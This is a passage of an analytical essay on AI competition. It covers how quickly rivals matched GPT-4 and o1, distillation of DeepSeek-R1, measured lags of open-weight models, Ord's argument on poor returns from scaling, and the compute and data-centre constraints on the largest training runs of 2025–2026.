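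By early 2022, OpenAI's competitors had caught up in compute. Google had trained PaLM with eight times as much as GPT-3, and DeepMind had Chinchilla. But Google's larger training run did not make it the market leader that year. Gwern remarked at the time that both of Google's laboratories seemed unable to ship products, and predicted that the large companies would not release their models to the public for fear of embarrassment. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In later notes, Gwern calls this the most important prediction the 2022 essay got wrong, and adds that nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw how popular a somewhat better model with a more convenient website would become.

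So OpenAI's early belief did put it ahead, but much of the benefit came from luck and its willingness to release what it had. Releasing a model also shrinks the lead by showing competitors what is possible. In 2020, a commenter on Jones's post wondered why OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, since this gave competitors clear warning of what the model could do. OpenAI had little choice, because it needed income and investors. ChatGPT repeated the warning on a much larger scale. After that, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered Google Brain and DeepMind to merge and had DeepMind build a rival model, Gemini.

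## GPT-4 and o1: how soon rivals caught up

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and Gemini was Google's answer to it. GPT-4 was the first model to take more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train. Epoch AI estimates $2.1 \times 10^{25}$, about 70 times GPT-3's compute, and press reports put the cost at up to $100 million. Jones had expected this jump in scale within months of GPT-3, but it took almost three years, and OpenAI was the company that made it. For most of the following year, no other company had a model as good.

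### What it took to match GPT-4

Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4, and reported that it scored 90.0% on the MMLU exam, against 86.4% for GPT-4. But Gemini had worked through each question 32 times, and it scored 83.7% under the same conditions as GPT-4. Customers couldn't use it until February 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came out in March 2024 and narrowly beat GPT-4 under equal conditions. OpenAI's lead lasted between nine months and a year, depending on which of these counts as a match.

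Developers elsewhere took a little longer. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale, the first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 appeared in May 2024, according to Epoch AI. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is usually counted as the first model at GPT-4's level with open weights, which are trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Meta released it in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4.

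Early followers spent more on compute than OpenAI had spent on GPT-4, and only developers who arrived later saved large amounts. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the compute for GPT-4 cost $78 million, compared with $191 million for Gemini Ultra and $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B.

| Open-weight model | Released | Months after GPT-4 | Training FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
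| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 16 | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 1.8 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 21 | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | about a sixth |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | March 2025 | 24 | $2.3 \times 10^{24}$ | about a ninth |

DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma score a few points higher than the original GPT-4 on Epoch's index. DeepSeek-V3's compute saving works out at a factor of 2.8 a year and Gemma's at 3.0. These figures are close to the usual estimates of algorithmic progress, although two hand-picked models can't establish a rate.

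Google and Meta paid more than OpenAI had, partly because they were aiming higher than GPT-4. OpenAI had also published almost nothing about how it built the model, so they had to work out much of the method themselves. A formula in which costs fall smoothly describes what the best-informed developer would pay at each date, and a company in a hurry may pay much more. By the break-even test set out earlier, a year's lead on a $100 million run pays for itself if it brings in about $75 million of extra profit, which a product as popular as ChatGPT could plausibly earn.

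### Cheaper for followers, better for leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, explains how a capability can spread while the same few companies stay in front. In their model, a developer invests $i$ dollars in training. The price of hardware, $f_h$, determines how many operations the money buys, and the quality of the algorithms, $f_a$, determines what performance $p$ those operations produce:

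$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Both functions improve over time, so a given performance gets cheaper (the access effect) and a given budget buys more (the performance effect).

The access effect can be very large. Training a classifier to label ImageNet images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of the price, which is a fall by a factor of about 3.2 a year.

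The leaders still reach new capabilities first, because improvements in efficiency help them as well as their rivals. Suppose a capability appears only above some level of performance that nobody can reach at first, whatever they spend. As efficiency improves, the developer with the largest budget crosses the threshold first, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then, the same improvements have carried the largest developer well past the threshold, and perhaps over another one that nobody else can reach yet.

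The leader may have a monopoly on a capability until the next developer reaches it. It doesn't need to block rivals, because for a while none of them can afford to follow. Pilz, Heim and Brown include trading and litigation among the adversarial settings in which a small edge can decide who wins.

Large developers have raised their spending much faster than small ones, and they keep more of their methods secret than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. These changes mostly help the leaders, and the simplest version of the model leaves them out because it assumes fixed budgets and shared methods.

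### How long a smaller budget has to wait

Suppose a follower has a fixed budget $R$ times smaller than the leader's, and the cost of a given capability falls by a factor $g$ each year. The follower can afford what the leader has today after $T$ years, where $g^T = R$, so

$$T = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

If costs fall fourfold a year, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget waits $\ln 100 / \ln 4$, or about 3.3 years. With a tenth of the budget, it waits about 1.7 years. The wait depends on the logarithm of the budget ratio, so each tenfold cut in the follower's budget adds the same 1.7 years.

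The fourfold figure depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, which the table combines with the 1.3-fold yearly gain from hardware.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Total fall in cost per year | Wait with a tenth of the budget | Wait with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.6 times | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
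| 3 times | 3.9 times | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 6 times | 7.8 times | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

A follower with a tenth of the budget would wait about six months if the compute needed for a given capability fell 60-fold a year, the top of the range in *The Closing Window*. None of GPT-4's followers appears to have caught up that fast.

Whether small followers share fully in these gains is also disputed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that many of the gains may appear mainly at large scale. Epoch AI's Anson Ho writes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs. If a method triples the leader's efficiency but only doubles a small follower's, the top row of the table applies to the follower and the middle row to the leader.

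A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* seems to point the other way. It found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less. But a model that needs little compute to run can still need a lot to train. In open-weight models, the ratio of training text to active parameters (those a model uses on each token) has grown by a factor of about 3.1 a year, and recent models use about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Their developers make up for small size by training on more data. The consumer-hardware result therefore doesn't settle whether a developer with little training compute benefits equally from new algorithms, and the slower rates in the table should be taken seriously for small followers.

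### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Earlier models had mostly learned by predicting text. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on hard problems rose both with more training in reasoning and with more time to reason about each question, so developers could now use compute to improve a model without making it larger. OpenAI disclosed few details of the training and hid the raw reasoning from users, which made o1 hard for competitors to copy.

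DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview. Anyone could download R1's parameters for free, and DeepSeek published a paper explaining the method. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1. R1 was slightly ahead on MATH, another mathematics test, and about four points behind on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

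DeepSeek started from its existing model, V3, and used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The model attempts the same problem many times. A program checks each final answer, or runs the code the model has written, and gives a reward $r_i$ of, say, 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Each attempt then gets a score relative to the rest of its group:

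$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four attempts out of sixteen succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the words in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all sixteen succeed or all fail, the problem contributes nothing to training. Nobody has to write out examples of good reasoning, because this trial and error reinforces habits that lead to correct answers, such as checking a result or starting again. In a first experiment that used only this process, V3's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek then added some worked examples and further rounds of training to make R1 readable and more generally useful.

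The widely quoted figure of about $6 million for R1 covers only final training runs, and a newcomer could not have built the model for that amount. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final run at $5.6 million, assuming its chips rented for $2 an hour, and said that this excluded earlier research and experiments. It later put the additional training for R1 at $294,000. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers alone had cost well over a billion dollars, though the company could use them for many other models too. Most compute at AI companies goes to experiments, and Epoch AI found that this was true even of MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers with small budgets.

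Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and guesses that o1 took $4 \times 10^{25}$, ten times as much, although the o1 figure rests on an assumption about which model OpenAI started from. DeepSeek also charged users much less, about $2.19 per million output tokens against OpenAI's $60.

This catch-up was unusually fast. *How far behind are open models?*, discussed below, finds that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release. Reasoning models were new, nobody had yet spent very much on training them, and DeepSeek already had a strong model to build on. But OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, in December 2024, a month before R1, and it released o3 the following April. No Chinese model passed o3 on Epoch AI's index until January 2026, nine months after o3's release, when Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 narrowly did so with an estimated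 $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

Catching up on benchmarks also took little business away from OpenAI at first. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. By contrast, they think two open models from the summer of 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. If they are right, o1's lead kept its commercial value for a year or more after rivals caught up technically. They may be too harsh on R1, which many developers at least experimented with, but the difference between a technical and a commercial lead matters when estimating what a lead is worth.

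### Distillation into smaller models

R1 also became a source of training material. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek collected R1's solutions to many problems and trained much smaller models on them, including several from the Qwen2.5 family, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released for free. Epoch AI gives these scores:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
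|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The first row understates R1's size, because R1 has 671 billion parameters in total and uses only 37 billion on each token. The 32-billion-parameter model trained to copy R1 is about a twentieth as large and keeps most of its ability. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a model of that size, but this was much less effective than copying R1 and reached only 47% on AIME.

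Distillation is astonishingly cheap. Epoch puts the amount of text needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training the 14-billion-parameter model on that much text takes

$$6 \times (14 \times 10^{9}) \times (4 \times 10^{9}) \approx 3.4 \times 10^{20} \text{ FLOP}$$

Alibaba had used about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train the base model, nearly 5,000 times as much as the later training on R1's text. Generating that text with R1 takes a similarly small amount of compute. The follower needs a good base model and access to a strong teacher, and in this case both were free.

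As distilled models get smaller, their MATH scores hold up well but their AIME scores collapse, so a company that tested only on easier problems would overestimate how much capability it had copied. Ho warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, and that small models are often worse at recalling facts. Ho guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities by several times. The saving can be far larger for a narrow skill like school mathematics.

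### How methods spread

OpenAI told competitors very little about how o1 worked, but they learned from its release that the approach worked. Ho calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that many athletes broke once one had shown it was possible. It resembles Wiener's argument about the atomic bomb. Several developers had reasoning models within months. Similarly, in biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

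A follower that knows something is possible avoids dead ends, but it still has to find the details and train its own model. Even if it understood the leader's method on the day of release, its training run would take perhaps three months, and the leader would use that time to improve.

AI developers used to publish most of the technical details in scientific papers, and some, such as DeepSeek, still do. The leaders now publish less but still read what others publish, so a paper from a poorer developer also helps its richer competitors. This weakens the common idea that openness mainly favours the followers.

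Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs, as when researchers left OpenAI for the French company Mistral. But the richest companies can hire people away from everyone else. Epoch AI reports that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. The leaders probably gain at least as much knowledge from staff moves as they lose.

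Distillation is more one-sided, because the leader has little to learn from a weaker model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using its Claude models this way. According to Ho, MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, about 25 times what it takes to distil R1. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a November report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, though how much is hard to test. Distillation can't easily explain R1 itself, because o1's reasoning was hidden. Ho also points out that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning as well as distillation.

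The more widely a company sells a model, the more output rivals can use to copy it. A leader can slow this distillation by keeping its best model private or selling it only to chosen customers, but it then gives up some of the income the lead was supposed to bring.

### The measured lag

The usual way to measure how far followers are behind is to take the best open-weight or Chinese model on a given day and find the last date when the best frontier model was no better. Epoch AI did this for each day from January to late May 2026 and found that open-weight models were four months behind on average. It counted an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. When it required the open model to score higher, the average rose to six months.

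The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate. When CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 in 2026, it included two tests that developers could not have seen. It put the model about eight months behind the leading American ones.

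Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trailed the frontier in cybersecurity by four to seven months, Semafor reported in August (*Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open model near the upper end of the four-to-seven-month range.

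The latest figures, from 3 December 2026, are in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

| Source | Followers | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese models | Many benchmarks | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
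| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models | Many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General index | 177 days |

A lag grows daily until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later, although neither it nor the model it matched had changed. Headlines tend to appear when the lag is shortest. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) covered the arrival of Kimi K3, which was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its parameters came out. Axios made a stronger point about prices, because a model close to the frontier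 that costs 40% less, and that customers can run themselves, limits what the leaders can charge.

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, so they understate the lead inside the laboratories. Models only a few months apart can also differ greatly on a particular task. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute and CAISI gave models 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3, a few months behind the most capable models, never took full control of the program, while those models did so in 20 cases on average.

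### Two forecasts

Gundlach and colleagues, in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, expect the advantage of having more compute to fade, whereas Ho, in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, expects developers with little compute to struggle.

The argument that a first mover's lead fades rests on diminishing returns, which eventually close the gap in loss between a developer that spends heavily and one with a fixed budget. Gundlach and colleagues think the gap will close even sooner for people who only want to run models. By the slowest estimate they cite, the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year. If the price falls tenfold, a user can afford to run a model ten times larger, which under Chinchilla's rule corresponds to 100 times the training compute. Users with small budgets can therefore quickly get closer to running the best model available.

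Ho notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. To make up a tenfold difference, a poorer company would need efficiency gains that its richer competitors don't share. Ho doubts that such a company can invent better methods faster, since it can run fewer experiments, and points out that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, produced scaling laws, modern language models and reasoning models. Copying methods wouldn't give it an advantage, because richer companies can use the same methods. The remaining option is distillation, which Ho thinks narrows the gap without closing it.

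The forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because a gap in quality can shrink while a gap in time grows. In the Meek Models calculation, the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year and the small developer's 3.9-fold. After $t$ years the small developer has reached the level that the leader had after

$$t \times \frac{\ln 3.9}{\ln 14} \approx 0.52\,t$$

years. After a decade it is nearly five years behind and falling further back. The difference in loss has nevertheless shrunk to less than half its peak, because the leader gained so little from those five years. Both teams could see their forecasts come true.

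The arithmetic changes for companies like Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose budgets also grow. If a follower always has a tenth of the leader's compute, and the effective compute of both grows 15-fold a year (fivefold from larger runs times threefold from better methods), its lag stays constant at $\ln 10 / \ln 15$ years, or about ten months. If distillation triples the follower's effective compute, the lag falls to about five months. This is a toy calculation, but most of the measured lags lie between those two figures. It suggests that followers have kept up by spending more every year as well as by copying, and that a follower whose budget stopped growing would soon fall further behind.

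Members of the Meek Models team have since narrowed their claim. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap between a big spender and a small one always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score. On a measure without a limit, under mild conditions, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. This double logarithm grows extremely slowly, rising by only 0.69 when compute goes from $10^{24}$ to $10^{48}$ FLOP.

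They give the example of two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so for this engineer the cheap model eventually becomes as good as the expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the model can finish reliably. Tasks have no maximum length, so for this engineer the expensive model stays ahead.

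On the same test, a follower can look nearly level with the leader in success rate but far behind in number of errors. Under the scaling law, a model's error rate on a fixed task falls roughly as $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is compute. With $\alpha = 0.155$, halving the errors takes about 90 times the compute. After ten years in the Meek Models calculation, the big spender's budget is over 300,000 times the small developer's, and its model makes about one seventh as many errors. If the small developer's model fails once in 1,000 tasks, the big spender's fails about once in 7,000. Their success rates are then 99.9% and about 99.99%, and few customers would pay extra for the difference. But a bank that runs a million such tasks a day might pay a great deal to have about 140 failures to clean up instead of 1,000. So a leader can lose its monopoly on a capability within months and still sell reliability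 that its followers can't match.

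## The largest training runs of 2025

A company that leads in compute can sell extra reliability only if that compute gives it a better model than its rivals have. In 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI announced four models that were each trained with more than twice GPT-4's compute. None of the four kept a clear lead for more than a few weeks.

### The four models

The training compute estimates below come from Epoch AI, as does the GPT-4 estimate used to calculate the last column, $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

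| Model | Developer | Date | Training FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ | 22 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | $6.4 \times 10^{25}$, possibly much more | 3 or more |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | previewed April 2025 | $5.2 \times 10^{25}$ | 2.5 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 24 |

The figure for GPT-4.5 is uncertain. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that the company trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and a training run might get 30% of that in practice. On those assumptions, GPT-4.5 took between 0.9 and 4.3 × $10^{26}$ FLOP and cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion.

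OpenAI was probably disappointed with GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model from the previous autumn, and calls this "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 scored 38% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with the 49% Anthropic had reported for Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said training the original version of that model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July, less than five months after releasing it.

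Meta announced Behemoth while still training it, and used it to train the smaller Llama 4 models. It then postponed Behemoth's release and had not released it by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Behemoth did not clearly beat competitors' best models on benchmarks.

Both of xAI's training runs were probably larger. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated at over $10^{26}$ FLOP, and to train it xAI first had to build its Colossus cluster in Memphis, with more than 100,000 H100s. Grok 3 reached the top of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it about five weeks later.

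Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, or about 102 days on 100,000 chips, and cost $490 million. The estimate relies on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI warns are often vague. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025) reports that the model scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, against 26.9% for second place. The 44.4% was for Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several copies of the model at once and lets them use tools. A single copy without tools scored about 25%, so much of the record score came from inference and tools.

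OpenAI released GPT-5, which Epoch AI calls a new state-of-the-art model, 29 days after Grok 4. By the break-even test set out earlier, xAI needed about $50 million of extra profit from its 29-day lead, because waiting would have cut the cost of its $490 million run by roughly that much. xAI's spending also had a more lasting benefit, taking it from a new company to the frontier in about two years. That is a good argument for spending heavily to catch up, but it is little evidence on whether heavy spending keeps a company ahead.

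### GPT-5's smaller training run

OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier numbered GPT had taken roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before.

The balance between two stages of training changed. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Post-training covers everything after that, including the reinforcement learning behind o1. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. The new reasoning methods made extra post-training so useful that, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer could reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a model that used to need $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million of pretraining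 and the same $2 million of post-training.

OpenAI probably carried out the large pretraining run for GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024. The timing was unlucky, because in September OpenAI also released the o1 preview, which showed a cheaper way to improve a model. Something similar happened with Gopher, except that DeepMind took 16 months to publish the better training method.

OpenAI could have put GPT-4.5 through the same reasoning training, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time and the experimental compute. Every trial takes longer and costs more on a large model, and reinforcement learning needs problems that take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. This competition seems to have pushed OpenAI into a smaller run, because a smaller model was quicker to improve, whereas the treasure argument predicts that competition will push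 developers into larger runs.

OpenAI's overall spending on compute for research and development still rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The final training run for GPT-4.5 accounted for less than a quarter of the 2024 figure, even at the top of the range above. Most of the rest presumably went on experiments, which are how a developer finds out that a cheaper method works.

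GPT-5 also fits a wider pattern in which the models with the most compute were often not the ones with the best performance. Epoch AI reports that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest runs were growing fivefold a year, which would have made them about 56 times larger over the same period.

This comparison is weakened by how Epoch AI estimates compute when a developer discloses little. It often infers the figure from benchmark scores, so a model that does unusually well for its compute may be credited with more than it used. Such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error would make efficient models look less efficient, and it is small compared with some of the gaps in compute between models. A comment under *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* estimates that an updated DeepSeek-R1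 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 took 100 to 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. With Epoch AI's lower figure for GPT-4.5, the ratio is about 20. Yet GPT-4.5 scored about 37% on the AIME mathematics competition, where even the original R1 had scored 79.8%.

### Ord on poor returns

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had argued in January 2025, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), that people misread scaling laws as good news. The laws are reliable, but what they reliably describe is a very poor return. Ord defines accuracy, $a$, as one divided by the loss. The 2020 scaling law then becomes

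$$C = k\,a^{20}$$

where $C$ is the compute required and $k$ is a constant. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of its size, but the powers they meet in practice are rarely higher than three. Here the exponent is 20. Better algorithms reduce $k$, by about a factor of three each year on the estimate Ord uses, but leave the exponent alone.

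Grok 3 had 22 times GPT-4's compute. Under the 2020 scaling law, that increase would cut the loss by 14% if the methods stayed the same. Under the later formula, which includes a floor on the loss, the cut would be less than 3%, or about 0.05, using the constants from *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. The original Chinchilla formula gives a similar difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla, and Chinchilla scored nearly eight points higher on the MMLU exam. So xAI could expect a noticeable improvement, but a rival with better methods could easily match it.

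In October 2025 Ord extended the argument to reinforcement learning. OpenAI had published charts of o1's score on AIME against the compute used. Using 100 times more inference compute on each question raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so using it to go from 20% to 80% should take 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 roughly fits this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

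Ord then asked what would match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next.

| Where the extra compute goes | Increase that lifts a score from 20% to 80% | Increase that matches one GPT generation |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | no estimate | 100 times |
| Inference | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Developers could at first scale up reinforcement learning without adding much to total training compute, because they had used so little of it. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 units, or about 9%. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that the company was already using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From there, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, which is 5.5 times as much. Ord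 concluded that the gains that needed little extra compute were nearly over and that further progress would depend on letting models think for longer, which raises the cost of each use.

The million-fold estimate is much less certain than the slopes. Ord read the slopes off charts from which OpenAI had removed the numbers on the compute axis, then multiplied several rough ratios together. If reinforcement learning needs one and a half times as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does, instead of twice as many, the estimate falls to about 32,000-fold. That is still far too large an increase to be a practical way to gain a whole GPT generation. The argument against scaling up reinforcement learning alone therefore holds even if the estimate is far off, though it assumes that methods stay roughly as they were in 2024 and 2025.

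Ord also says developers might be right to spend anyway, because a model's value can grow much faster than its accuracy. A system that could do half of all human work would be enormously valuable even if the last small reduction in loss had been very expensive. The industry looks roughly like what Ord says would happen if financial returns grow faster than spending, with a few companies each investing as much as they can.

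### Whether large pretraining pays off later

Another reading of 2025 is that OpenAI spent its money in the wrong order. The blogger tmychow argues in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that a model with more pretraining needs less inference to produce output of the same quality, so developers who want to scale up reasoning will eventually return to larger pretraining runs.

The way reinforcement learning works gives some support to this. In the method behind R1, the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. If the pretrained model solves a hard problem 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or 15%. If more pretraining raises its success rate to 10%, the chance is 81%. The stronger model can therefore learn from most problems of this kind, while the weaker one wastes most of the compute it spends on them.

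Epoch AI also expected larger runs to return, because post-training compute had been growing perhaps tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months, after which a developer could expand it only by expanding the whole compute budget. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

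Grok 4 was the closest thing in 2025 to a public test of combining a very large pretraining run with an equally large amount of reinforcement learning. It set records, but Transformer found it no dramatic improvement over smaller competitors, and GPT-5 was released within a month. The combination worked, but it did not give xAI a lasting advantage.

The evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that its compute spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The models of 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, are far more capable than those of 2025, so Ord's diminishing returns evidently did not stop progress. Yet Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Developers publish too little for outsiders to tell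 whether the improvement came from larger pretraining, better reinforcement learning or more inference. The forecast about GPT-6 remains unconfirmed.

If Grok 4 is still the largest run, a compute overhang has opened up again. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated how many GPT-4-scale runs the largest single site could complete in a month. Twenty such runs take $4.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, so a three-month run there could have reached about $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, or 2.5 times Grok 4's compute. Lee expected xAI's newer Colossus 2 to more than double that capacity by the end of 2026. By the end of 2027, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin should be able to do 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month, and a three-month run there would use about 28 times Grok 4's compute.

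### Chips, power and buildings

A company that wants to use such an overhang must already own a suitable data centre. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in the scale of a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a model and releasing it. A developer spending up to about $30 million can rent chips almost immediately. At $10 billion to $30 billion, it needs a very large data centre, and perhaps a power plant, which takes two or three years to build. At around $300 billion, the world would need new chip factories, which take four or five years to build.

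Long lead times also make investors cautious, since they wait longer to learn whether the last expansion paid off. Few would finance a thousandfold increase at once when they could finance a tenfold increase and see the revenue before deciding on more. In 2025 Epoch AI thought that a simple extrapolation pointed to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but that lead times would delay it to about 2035.

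That slowdown had not clearly arrived by September 2026. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. This is equivalent to growing 2.3 times a year, close to the 2.2 times a year at which OpenAI's stock of compute was growing in 2025. However, power capacity does not measure spending directly, and builders had ordered the sites that opened in 2026 well before then, so the slowdown may still be ahead.

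Lead times restore some of the first-mover argument's force. A follower can copy a published method in months, but may need years to run it at full scale if it hasn't already ordered chips and power. It has to order hardware early, but it can wait to choose a training run until it knows what works, as OpenAI might have done in 2024.

### What xAI did with its clusters

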